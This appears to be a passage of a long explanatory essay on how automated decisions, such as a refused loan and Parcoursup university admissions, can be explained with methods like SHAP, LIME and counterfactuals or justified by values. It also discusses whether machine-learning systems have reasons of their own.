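# Explaining automated decisions by the values behind them, and the dispute over what values are

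## Automated decisions and what people ask about them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, employers to sift candidates, and hospitals to prioritise patients for treatment. The organisation that uses the system is its deployer, and the person the decision is about is the decision subject. Deployers hope for quicker and more consistent decisions than unaided staff would make. They also hope for more accurate and objective ones, as Douglas (2025) notes in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*.

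Often the software only recommends, and a member of staff formally has the last word. This matters less than it sounds. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, describe a system that a company built for Austria's public employment agency to predict how employable each job-seeker was. Counsellors would have been free to overrule it, but only if they gave a reason, which makes going along with it the easy course. (The agency put the system on hold in 2021, over privacy objections, before it ever went live.)

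Broadly, an explanation of such a decision can either describe how the system reached it or name the values the decision should serve, such as fairness or protecting people from debts they cannot repay. Some laws, including the European Union's, already require deployers to explain certain automated decisions.

### One refused loan

An example adapted from Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, illustrates how the usual explanations work. A loan applicant earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job, and has recently defaulted on debts twice. The lender's model, trained on records of past borrowers, estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, which for this applicant is 0.8. The lender refuses every application with an estimate above 0.5, so it refuses this one.

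So the decision has two parts, a prediction that comes from data and a threshold that the lender sets. The lender has to choose how much error to accept when setting it. If the model's probabilities are accurate, one in five applicants who score 0.8 would have repaid, but the rule rejects them all. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call this accepting an "inductive risk", and they treat the level of risk as an ethical choice that the decision maker has to make.

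What would the lender tell the applicant? A common choice is a feature attribution, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs (its "features"). It starts from a base score, the model's average output over all the cases in the data, and lists how far each fact about the applicant pushed the score up or down. Here the base risk score is 0.4. The two defaults add 0.3, the low income adds 0.2 and the stable job takes off 0.1:

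0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.8

The best-known method of this sort is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), cites a survey of British financial firms that found SHAP among the most widely used explanation methods. The contributions are called "SHAP values", where "value" just means a number.

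The 0.3 for the defaults takes some work to compute, because features interact. SHAP starts from the score the model would be expected to give if nobody knew anything about the applicant, then reveals the features one at a time and notes how the expected score moves. The size of each step depends on the order. Suppose that learning of the defaults first moves the expected score from 0.4 to 0.6, and learning of the income then moves it to 0.9. Suppose that in the reverse order the income moves it from 0.4 to 0.5 and the defaults then move it to 0.9. (The job takes off 0.1 wherever it comes.) SHAP takes the average:

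| Revealed first | Defaults add | Income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Income | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The averaging rule comes from game theory, where it is used to split a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only way of adding up contributions that meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output. A missing feature must have a contribution of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before, that feature's contribution must not fall.

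These numbers don't show whether the applicant would have got the loan with a clean record. Subtracting the 0.3 for the defaults leaves 0.5, which is not above the threshold, but that subtraction does not give the score of an otherwise identical applicant with no defaults. That score appears nowhere in the attribution. Nor does the subtraction give the expected score when the income and the job are known and the defaults are not, which is 0.4 on the figures in the table. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this problem. It covers SHAP and any other method whose contributions sum to the gap between the output and the base and which treats non-interacting features separately. For models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, a person who relies on such a method can do no better than random guessing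 at working out how a change in one feature would affect the output. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to simple linear models, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets. Its remedy is to change the input, run the model again and see what happens to the output.

### What LIME and counterfactuals deliver

Two other widely used methods do roughly that. One is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It generates many slightly altered copies of the case, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features. The loan applicant would get a short list of weights, something like "near your case, defaults push the risk up strongly and income pulls it down a little".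 Because the list describes the simple model, its accuracy about the lender's model depends on how well the simple model fits. If the lender's model is highly nonlinear even close to the applicant's case, no such list may be faithful.

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. For an applicant much like the one here, Tajouri and colleagues suggest a monthly income of at least 1,200 euros together with no defaults in the past year. Usually more than one such statement is possible. A much higher income with the defaults left in place, for example, might also have brought the score below 0.5, so someone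 has to choose which statement the applicant hears. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change but concede that it is not always the most useful, since people can change some things about themselves and not others. An applicant can look for better pay but can only wait for a default to stop being recent.

The methods also differ in what they compare the applicant with. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of research in philosophy and psychology, concludes that people who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened rather than something else. The refused applicant wants to know why the answer was no rather than yes. SHAP compares the applicant with the average case. A counterfactual compares refusal with approval, which is probably a large part of why lay people find it easier to follow. It can still miss what matters most to the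 applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. For example, a statement about income alone would not show that the lender had recorded one of the defaults by mistake.

The explanations so far each concern one decision and are called local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants. One simple way to build a global explanation from local ones is to take each feature's SHAP contribution for every applicant, drop the sign, and average. A feature that adds 0.3 for one applicant and subtracts 0.3 for another then has an importance of 0.3. The result ranks features by their overall effect on the model's output but doesn't show the direction of that effect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that customers mostly need local explanations,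 while developers, validators and regulators mostly need global ones.

An explanation of one decision can't substitute for an explanation of the whole model, or the reverse, because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature can matter a great deal overall and hardly at all in a given case, or vice versa. But a local explanation can reveal a fault in the whole model that its accuracy score does not. One classifier they examined sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right about 94% of the posts it had not seen before. LIME showed that for one post it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

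How far to trust any of these methods is unsettled. For a complex model, they give approximations made after the decision, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes several competing tests of whether an explanation matches what the model did. Even a perfectly faithful attribution for the refused loan would leave out much of what the applicant may want to know.

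### Three questions

A loan applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may be asking at least three different things: what produced the result, why that is an acceptable way to decide who gets a loan, or by whose standard it is acceptable. The second is a request for a justification rather than an explanation.

People do ask all of these. Schmude and colleagues invited 24 people with little or no technical background to question a researcher about either the Austrian employment system or a health wristband for older people, and then to vote on whether to adopt it. Of roughly 390 questions, 187 were about technical matters such as features, outputs and errors. Eighteen were about the intention behind the system, four about who was responsible for deploying it, and nine about whether deploying it was right at all. The researchers had no information to give in reply to those last nine, because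 the answer depends on personal judgement. The counts are a weak guide to what a refused applicant would ask, because many of the technical questions came up only after the researchers had handed out a list of sample questions, and because the participants were voting on a proposal rather than living with a refusal. Participants who saw high risks in a system wanted to know about the intentions behind it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked, and this result may be more telling than the counts.

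The attribution addresses only the first question. If the lender refused only scores above 0.85, the applicant would get the loan, but the attribution would still be 0.4, plus 0.3, plus 0.2, minus 0.1, because it divides up the score and the threshold is not part of the score. It also doesn't show who set the threshold or for what purpose. Tajouri and colleagues make a similar complaint about plain-language explanations. An applicant who hears that their income is below the required level may well not know who set that level or why they chose it.

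A threshold does carry a purpose, because the right place to set it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Assume again that the model's probabilities are accurate. If a lender accepts an applicant with risk p, the chance of a default is p. If it refuses, the chance that it has turned away someone who would have repaid is 1 − p. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the lender should refuse exactly when p is above 0.5. If a default is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold drops to 0.2, and the lender should refuse even someone with the average score of 0.4. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a default, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the applicant, whose score is not above 0.8, gets the loan. So a threshold of 0.5 amounts to a judgement that the two mistakes are equally bad, whether or not anyone at the lender thought of it that way.

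A lender will probably weigh lost interest against lost capital, while the applicant will think of what the loan was for, and perhaps also of what a third default would do to them. Tajouri and colleagues sketch a reply that a lender might give, which is that the credit policy exists to keep applicants out of financial risk they cannot bear, and that the threshold balances access to credit against responsible lending. That is a serious answer to the second question. An applicant could still accept that protection from debt is a good aim and object that the risk was theirs to take. This objection raises the third question, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. They count a decision as correct when it fits the decision maker's own principles, even if those principles are not morally justified. An applicant can use this standard to challenge a decision, for instance by showing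 that the lender has broken its own rule, but not to dispute the rule itself.

Someone chose what the model should predict, as well as the threshold. It predicts default, but it could have predicted whether the loan would leave the borrower better or worse off. Huang and Grote recall a notorious case in health care, where a system used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed, but the costs did not match the needs. Even an exact attribution for such a system would divide the wrong quantity among the inputs.

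To answer the second question, a lender has to say what its way of deciding is good for, and to answer the third, it has to defend whose idea of the good it used. Both answers appeal to values. Schmude and colleagues had their participants rate risks and benefits partly because words like "fairness" and "trust" have no fixed meaning in everyday speech, so different people's reports are hard to compare. The word "value" has the same problem. Two people can agree that a lending system ought to serve the right values and disagree about what sort of thing a value is.

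## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

Whatever values are, a lender can cite one to explain a decision or to justify it. A lender that refuses every applicant with a risk above 0.5 might say that worry about borrowers' debts led it to set this limit. That is an explanation, and it is wrong if the lender never considered those debts. The lender might also argue that this worry makes the limit acceptable. That is a justification, and it can fail even if everything in it is true, for example because an applicant's debts are the applicant's own business.

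Hénin and Le Métayer, who designed a system called Algocate for contesting automated decisions, define explanation and justification in terms that Tajouri and colleagues quote and then revise. For Hénin and Le Métayer, an explanation transfers knowledge from the system to the person asking. It is descriptive and intrinsic, meaning that it needs only facts about the system. A justification is normative and extrinsic, because calling an outcome good requires referring to something outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of their income, and cites the rules on consumer credit. The applicant objects that they have just found a permanent job. The lender then justifies the refusal, without describing the model, by replying that the rules exist to prevent over-indebtedness and that it has to hold everyone to the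 same standard.

The contrast between descriptive and normative separates explanation from justification better than the one between intrinsic and extrinsic does. An account of why the lender picked 0.5 might describe a meeting, or a setting that no one changed. The meeting is outside the system, but an account of it is still descriptive. Tajouri and colleagues prefer a definition that allows for this. An explanation, they write, gives the characteristics of the process that actually led to the decision, and its aim is understanding. A justification offers reasons meant to establish that the decision is legitimate, and the affected person must be able to find those reasons reasonable.

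They depart from Hénin and Le Métayer on two points. First, they argue that a justification need not refer to an outside norm, since a lender might appeal to an aim it shares with the applicant. Hénin and Le Métayer can accept this with little change to their view if a shared aim counts as a norm, but if only laws and published principles count, they have to deny that many ordinary justifications are justifications at all.

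The other, more fundamental departure is that, for Tajouri and colleagues, a justification is meant to gain the recipient's assent. They take this from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that arguing means trying to win over a particular audience and that no argument is binding in itself. So a lender that has cited the right rule and applied it correctly may still have to persuade the applicant.

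Tajouri and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about whether the applicant actually has to agree. They want decisions to be "justified in the eyes of their recipients", yet they accept a lender's appeal to its credit policy as a justification because a reasonable person could accept the reasons while disliking the outcome. This weaker requirement is safer, because if actual agreement were enough, a deployer could justify almost anything to people who were too tired or too badly informed to object. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, gives the recipient's verdict a more practical role. A decision maker is accountable to someone if it owes them a justification and may face a sanction if they find it inadequate.

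Even with good definitions, one often can't tell an explanation from a justification by reading it. A loan officer might say that two recent defaults outweigh a stable job, and mean it as a defense of the decision. An auditor who thinks the lender far too strict might write the same thing in a report, only to describe the lender's reasoning. *Argumentation and explanation in the law* (2023) holds that the two can have identical content and differ only in purpose and perspective. On this account, I justify a decision if the reasons for it prevail given my own beliefs and attitudes, and I rationally explain someone else's decision if the reasons prevail given theirs. This only works for explanations that consist of reasons, which a list of SHAP contributions does not. But most letters to applicants do give reasons, and a sentence like "we refused because two recent defaults make repayment unlikely"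 leaves open whether the lender is reporting its thinking or defending it.

### Four kinds of answer to the refused applicant

Tajouri and colleagues sort explanations and justifications into four models. They draw mainly on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished kinds of action by what makes each rational. Each model can supply either an explanation or a justification. For the refused loan, the lender's answers might be roughly as follows.

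| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The model put your risk of default at 0.8, and we refuse above 0.5. | The model is accurate and meets accepted statistical standards. |
| Norm-oriented | We chose the limit in order to comply with the rules on consumer credit. | The limit complies with the rules on consumer credit, whatever led us to it. |
| Expressive | We chose the limit to protect our capital. | Like you, we want to keep people out of debts they cannot repay. |
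| Communicative | Ask about our assessment until it makes sense to you. | Tell us your objections, and we will answer them or think again. |

A technical explanation only has to be correct, and it suits developers well. A lender who uses it as a justification is asking the applicant to accept the refusal because the model is good. In one of the sample accounts that Tajouri and colleagues wrote for developers, the model has an "AUC" of 0.91, which means that if one picks a defaulter and a repayer at random, there is a 91% chance that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk. In the same account, one type of error remains common among applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. An applicant in that group could understand the 91% and still not see why they should accept the refusal.

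A norm-oriented explanation describes the norms that shaped the system, how the designers interpreted them, and how they built them in. A norm-oriented justification can cite a norm that nobody had in mind during the design, as long as the system complies with it. Tajouri and colleagues count this as a strength, because the lender can pick a norm that the applicant already accepts. This freedom also makes it easier for the lender to say whatever will please the applicant. And a norm that people accept in general may not persuade someone it seriously disadvantages, so the lender may have to show in detail why it has this effect in this case.

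The expressive model bears most directly on values, because it treats rationality as the sincere expression of motives, preferences and values. An expressive explanation gives the ones that the designer expressed in building the system, perhaps without realising it, while an expressive justification gives ones that the recipient can recognise as their own. Whether these are the same values is an empirical question, as Tajouri and colleagues say, and the justification fails if they differ.

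A designer's values are hard to infer from a decision threshold. A threshold of 0.5 treats a default and a wrongful refusal as equally bad, but it doesn't show which harms the lender considered, or whose. One lender might arrive at 0.5 by setting 1,000 euros of lost capital against 1,000 euros of lost interest. Another might judge the misery of unpayable debt to be as bad as the hardship of going without the loan. A developer might just leave the software's preset threshold unchanged. With the same model, all three would refuse exactly the same people. An expressive explanation therefore needs other evidence, such as the minutes of a meeting or the lender's conduct when its interests conflict with the borrower's. A lender that really cared about borrowers would also turn away some profitable customers, such as people who would repay on time by skipping meals.

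Suppose the lender cared only about its capital. The applicant wanted the loan to buy a car to get to work, and doesn't care about the lender's capital. The lender could look for common ground, perhaps by pointing out that a lender that loses its capital can't lend to anyone. It could change the policy. Or it could claim a concern for the applicant that it never had, which would be easy.

In the communicative model, the applicant and the lender exchange arguments, either until the applicant understands how the lender decided or to settle whether the decision was legitimate. Tajouri and colleagues take their test of understanding from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. The applicant must be able to answer a new, related question, not merely have received the information. An applicant who questions the decision's legitimacy might say that both defaults came from a short illness and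 that they have paid everything on time since. The lender might then concede that its general rule about defaulters may not fit this case and review it, so the exchange can change the decision as well as the explanation. Tajouri and colleagues think this model is particularly strong when the two sides' interests diverge, but it takes far more staff time than a standard letter.

### Refusals on Parcoursup

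Tajouri and colleagues try out the framework on university admissions in France. Since 2018, most applicants for a first-year place have gone through a national platform called Parcoursup. Its predecessor often used lotteries to choose between equally good candidates in crowded subjects such as medicine, law and psychology. In 2017, France's highest administrative court found that this practice had no legal basis.

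On Parcoursup, applicants list up to ten choices without ranking them, and each programme ranks its applicants. The platform then matches the two sides with a procedure derived from the Gale–Shapley algorithm. Programmes offer places from the top of their lists, applicants with several offers keep one, and the places they give up go to the next people down. In *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, a report to the French National Assembly, Courbon and Gumbs (2026) insist that the platform itself selects nobody. Teaching staff rank the applicants, mostly with automated tools known as "local algorithms", which Courbon and Gumbs consider too opaque. Even with a perfect account of the national algorithm, a refused applicant would therefore not know why a department ranked them low.

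Tajouri and colleagues report about 23,000 appeals a year to regional commissions, compared with 980,000 candidates in 2025, but many of the people counted were probably looking for a place somewhere rather than objecting to a refusal. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur (2026) describes them as candidates whom its staff contacted by phone and email and who then said they wanted personal support. The 500 to 1,000 requests a year that can reach a single department are better evidence of a demand for reasons. This figure comes from *Contester Parcoursup*, a 2024 book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie on which the case study relies heavily. Universities often answer with standard replies whose wording their legal and academic services have agreed in advance.

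The replies fall short of the four models in different ways. Technical support staff explain the platform to people who want to know whether a course is a sensible choice. The ministry values efficient matching, while parents complain that everyone hides behind the algorithm. Applicants want to make their case to someone who runs the course but rarely get the chance.

The norm-oriented answer from Parcoursup's designers is that the system complies with the 2018 law that created it and with data protection law. Few refused applicants seem to dispute this, but many believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice. By that norm, turning away an excellent student is wrong even if it is lawful. Hénin and Le Métayer would have to call the designers' answer a justification, since it appeals to an outside norm. Tajouri and colleagues can add that it was unlikely to persuade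 these applicants, because it doesn't appeal to the norm they hold.

Master's admissions run on a separate platform, and part of the problem there is honesty. Allouch and Espagno-Abadie report that the rules forbid selecting master's candidates by their grades, but that the head of one law programme said candidates were selected by grades anyway. Rejected candidates see that their level was "satisfactory" and that of admitted candidates was "excellent". One student with a respectable record, who had done internships and planned to become a notary, concluded that nobody had considered those plans. Graduates without a suitable place have a legal right to take their case to the regional head of education. The official ethics committee for both platforms, the Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master, says in its *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2026) that this procedure is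 of little use, because so many graduates use it to so little effect.

Parcoursup is a good counterexample to the claim that showing a decision to be lawful is enough to justify it to the person concerned. But a single case study can't show how common the problem is, and the discontent this one describes is strongest among very good students with educated, well-off parents, who are not typical. Surveys don't settle the question either. In 2019, 27% of students thought the platform unfair, while only 28% of users thought it fair in a 2022 Ipsos poll that a deputy quoted in the Assemblée nationale (2026).

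The case also doesn't show that dialogue would work better, because nobody compared applicants who were offered a conversation with applicants who were sent a standard letter. People who have lost a place they badly wanted may reject any reason, and some of their anger may be about the number of places. Courbon and Gumbs call Parcoursup a scapegoat for the underfunding of public universities. Tajouri and colleagues ask for further tests of their own framework.

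It may also be a mistake to treat the refused applicant as the only judge. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that governments that use algorithms owe the public a justification of the whole system, by standards that have been set politically. On this view the 2018 law matters a great deal, because it gives the public a standard for judging Parcoursup. Parcoursup does poorly by that standard. Courbon and Gumbs judge the platform a technical success and a political failure, since students change course about as often as before, failure rates in first degrees have barely fallen, and the social mix of students has hardly changed. These results are a serious objection to the system, whether or not good students get their first choice.

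### Acceptable but untrue

If a justification succeeds whenever people accept it, a false one can succeed. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company whose software rejects every job applicant who lives outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company justifies this by saying it prefers people who live nearby, to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. Many people would find this reasonable, but the real purpose may be to keep out applicants from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas.

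A feature attribution would show only that the address determined the decision, which the company already admits. A better test is to compare applicants who live equally close to the office, some on richer streets and some on poorer ones. If only proximity matters, the filter should treat them alike.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, favour justifications but warn that when no explanation backs one up, a deployer can tune it to please its readers while telling them nothing true about a system that may well discriminate. They add that people accept information more easily when it confirms what they already think. A deployer that knows its audience's values can therefore make its justification easier to accept, whether or not it shares those values.

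### Must a justification also be a true explanation?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that explaining a decision is different from justifying it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, a man donates blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting any patient at risk.

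Conversely, an act can be justified by reasons that played no part in causing it. An American appeals judge who reviews a trial judge's ruling assesses the reasons in the written opinion. The appeals judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too fond of the police, but this makes no legal difference if the reasons are sound. Babic and colleagues want to treat algorithms similarly. A patient who is low on the waiting list for a kidney needs to know whether the ranking is defensible, given things like medical need, the chance of a successful transplant and the exclusion of race. They conclude that the right that matters to decision subjects is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation. They also think, on practical grounds, that methods like LIME and SHAP can't provide the motivating reasons they are supposed to provide, whereas people can supply normative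 reasons for the output of a model that nobody understands.

They allow one exception, in a footnote: evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant. A bribe matters because the judge would have ruled the same way whatever the law said, so the written reasons didn't affect the ruling and don't help predict the next one. But the exception is hard to limit to bribery, because a lender's stated reasons can also have no effect on its decisions. Suppose a lender refuses applicants from one district above a risk of 0.5 and everyone else above 0.7. Either limit is a defensible attitude to risk, so the lender could send every refused applicant a letter with a good argument in it. Only someone who knows how the lender actually decides could see the wrong.

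Babic and colleagues could reply that an audit of the outcomes would catch this without anyone examining how the model works. They do want outcomes checked, and they imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as white ones. They say that whether the rule is still defensible depends on why this happens. The white patients may really be sicker, or the hospital may be failing to recognise illness in Black patients. Finding out which requires a true explanation of how the decisions came about, though not necessarily of the model's inner workings.

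So the "no" seems too strong, but so does the opposite answer, that a justification may cite only reasons that actually drove the decision. Whether a lender can honestly cite a reason it never had depends on what it claims. If it says "We set this limit to protect you" when it was thinking only of its capital, it is making a false claim about its past reasons. It can instead say "This limit protects people in your position", which could be true even if nobody at the lender intended it, but then it needs evidence of that effect. The company with the address filter would struggle to defend its filter even with a claim about effects. Hiring nearby may well help the local economy, but that doesn't justify shutting out poorer people who live just as near.

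### Why people affected by decisions may need both

EU law does not expressly require deployers to justify automated decisions, but Kolářová and Schmude argue that decision subjects need justifications as well as descriptions. They start from the psychological observation that people readily see purposes in things that seem to act purposefully, even geometric shapes moving on a screen. When a system makes a decision about them, people assume it reflects the intentions of the institution behind it. They want to know whether the outcome is right, and they can't learn that from a list of features.

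Kolářová and Schmude also argue that reasons help people decide whether to accept a decision or challenge it, and how. Someone who agrees with an institution's aims may find an unfavourable decision easier to accept. Someone who rejects the aims can challenge the policy instead of looking for a mistake in their own file. Finally, they expect that having to state its aims will make an institution more careful, because people can then hold it to them. If an organisation says its algorithm is neutral on race and a decision looks biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review. But they don't want this to shift the burden of oversight onto individuals, and say institutions should remain responsible for checking whether decisions are legitimate.

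This position paper tests none of these claims. The most relevant experiment it cites is a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues, in which people involved in food donation helped design the algorithm that distributed the food. They chose which values it should prioritize, such as access to food or travel time, and became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. But they had helped set the priorities, and a refused loan applicant who only reads about the lender's priorities might react differently.

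Kolářová and Schmude say a justification should be normative, give more than one point of view, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. They sketch two examples for the Austrian employment system. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that misclassifying job-seekers could harm them. The other lists the ethical principles that the institution says guided the system. But they define a justification as a description of the norms and values that guide a system's use, which blurs the distinction they want to make between explaining and justifying. Job-seekers who read the list of principles learn what the institution says it values, which is at best an explanation. To turn the list into a justification, someone has to argue that the principles are good and that the system lives up to them. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding another sheet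 on whether the system meets the principles in practice, which would probably be the most useful one for a sceptical job-seeker.

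## Whether a machine-learning system has reasons or values to report

The principles on such a list are the institution's. A lender might go further and write that "our system values responsible lending", which attributes a value to the software. That statement can be true only if the software has something that counts as a value.

For the refused applicant with two recent defaults, "the reason for the refusal" could mean the cause of the output, which consists of the numbers in the applicant's file, the model's learned weights and the threshold. It could also mean a loan officer's motivating reason, such as "this person has defaulted twice", which the officer would have even if the defaults belonged to somebody else with the same name. Or it could mean a normative reason. Two genuine defaults count in favour of the refusal, and the applicant's need for a car to get to work counts against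 it, even if nobody at the lender knows about that need.

Not every cause of a decision is a motivating reason for it. A hungry loan officer might refuse more people just before lunch without taking hunger to favour a refusal. Software's decisions have causes, and normative reasons exist whoever or whatever makes the decision. The dispute is about whether software can have motivating reasons.

### The case for saying that it can

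Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a machine-learning system can have reasons, and that people who work with the software need to know what those reasons are. Their main example is Herbert, a personnel manager who has the final say over a shortlist. He puts a candidate called April in his top three, but the software leaves her out. Herbert's reasons for wanting her are good but not conclusive. The software might be biased against Black women like April, or it might have detected that people with her mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, whatever he does is arbitrary, and it is hard to hold him responsible for it.

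1. People are responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the descriptions that matter, such as "discriminating against April" and not just "turning April down".
2. When Herbert and the software disagree, and his own reasons aren't conclusive, he can't know this without comparing his reasons with whatever the software relied on.
3. A motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining an output. The system need not be aware of it.
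4. Some of the software's input plays this role, and people can find out which, at least approximately.

Finding a machine-learning system's reasons or values is difficult, as Baum and colleagues admit. A neural network may contain no reasoning process, a hidden one, or one too strange for people to follow. They reply that people's accounts of their own actions also simplify something far more complicated, and that where no reasoning process exists, one can still interpret the system's behaviour from outside. LIME already does something similar when it fits a simple model to a system's outputs near one case.

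On this view, an explanation should do more than list influential features. It should state what the system treated as counting for or against the candidate, how strongly, and what it treated as cancelling something else. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. Herbert might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still wouldn't know whether the bribe merely cancelled the credit for Yale or counted against her in its own right.

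Some invented scores show the difference. Say that a candidate needs 65 points.

| Candidate's record | Score if the bribe only cancels the credit for Yale | Score if the bribe only counts against her |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Yale nor a bribe | 60 | 60 |
| Yale, no bribe | 70 | 70 |
| Yale and a bribe (April) | 60 | 60 |
| A bribe, but no Yale | 60 | 50 |

April's score and the counterfactual are the same whichever role the bribe plays. Herbert could find out which role it plays by running the software on an imaginary candidate whose mother tried bribery but who studied elsewhere. So there is a fact about the bribe's role, and one can test for it.

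Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, one can predict a chess program's moves fairly well by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win.

1. If a machine does a job that people used to do, an explanation good enough for judging a person's decision is good enough for judging the machine's, unless something special about the case calls for more.
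2. People judge one another's decisions by the beliefs and desires behind them. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what its members hoped to protect, and nobody asks for scans of their brains.
3. If treating a system as having beliefs and desires makes its behaviour easier to predict, it has them in the only sense that matters here.
4. Treating a neural network this way does make it easier to predict.

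Zerilli points to a tool for predicting reoffending that uses 137 variables, although two researchers found that they could predict its output from only a person's age and number of previous convictions. As far as outsiders know, that tool is not a neural network. His clearest case is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. As Zerilli reads it, the network believed that snow indicates a wolf. That is a bad reason, and knowing it is enough to reject the classification.

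Zerilli grants that some cases need a deeper explanation. One system linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatics more aggressively. Nobody can judge a recommendation based on such a correlation without knowing why the correlation holds.

### Graff's reply

Graff (2025) answers both arguments in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Graff sorts theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits explainable AI, the field that produced methods like LIME and SHAP.

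On causal and dispositional theories, an agent's reason is some state of the agent that leads to the act. Graff objects that a motivating reason involves a normative attitude, such as taking something to count in favour of an act, and that it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to such an attitude. If that is right, Baum and colleagues are wrong to think that information only has to play the right role in producing an output to be a system's reason.

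Better tools for looking inside networks might not settle this. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method for identifying which propositions each neuron supports, and how strongly. Interventions on a network based on these "reasons" changed its behaviour as expected, which is good evidence that the method identifies real causes. But these reasons describe how neurons update probabilities. Graff could accept every result and still point out that raising the probability of "this borrower will default" is different from treating a likely default as a reason to refuse the loan.

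On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows an act in a positive light from the agent's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation should therefore be able to answer further questions about why the agent cared. A loan officer, for example, can say why defaults matter, and whether they would matter less if the applicant had been ill at the time. Graff argues that opaque models and the methods for explaining them can't support such answers, because we can't assume that the models have recognisable concerns. Graff therefore rejects Zerilli's claim that predictive success is enough.

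*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* instead disputes Zerilli's comparison with people. People who give a reason for a decision tend to hold themselves to it, which makes the reason a better guide to their future conduct. A loan officer who has said that illness excuses a default will feel some pressure to excuse the next default caused by illness. The output of an explanation method does not influence the model's later decisions in this way.

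This dispute is partly about words. Zerilli allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs would do just as well if it were short and predicted the system's behaviour, and "snow raised the wolf score" meets that test. The table of April's scores also makes sense without the word "reason". Explanations would lose little without the word, and dropping it would help with Graff's practical worry that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on a system too much. An applicant who hears that the software "had its reasons" may well assume that it considered their situation.

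For values, it hardly matters who is right, because even Zerilli finds very little on the side of desires. He concedes that the desires of networks trained to predict from labelled examples are "somewhat trivial". On his account, the lender's model believes that recent defaults go with failure to repay, and it wants to produce a risk score. It has no wish to keep anyone out of debt. A loan shark could use the same model to find people who will fall behind and pay penalty fees, and not one of its weights would have to change. A value-based explanation of the refusal therefore can't be a report on this model alone. (Software that pursues a goal, like a chess program, or an agent that someone has programmed with explicit values, is a different matter.)

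### Judging systems by their outcomes

If the software has no reasons of its own, perhaps people should stop asking for them. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) starts from what people want explanations for: to check that decisions are fair, to keep some control over their own lives, and to spot harm to society. Sometimes knowing which fact made the difference is enough. For example, an applicant who learns that they were refused a mortgage because of a short loan history can start building a longer history.

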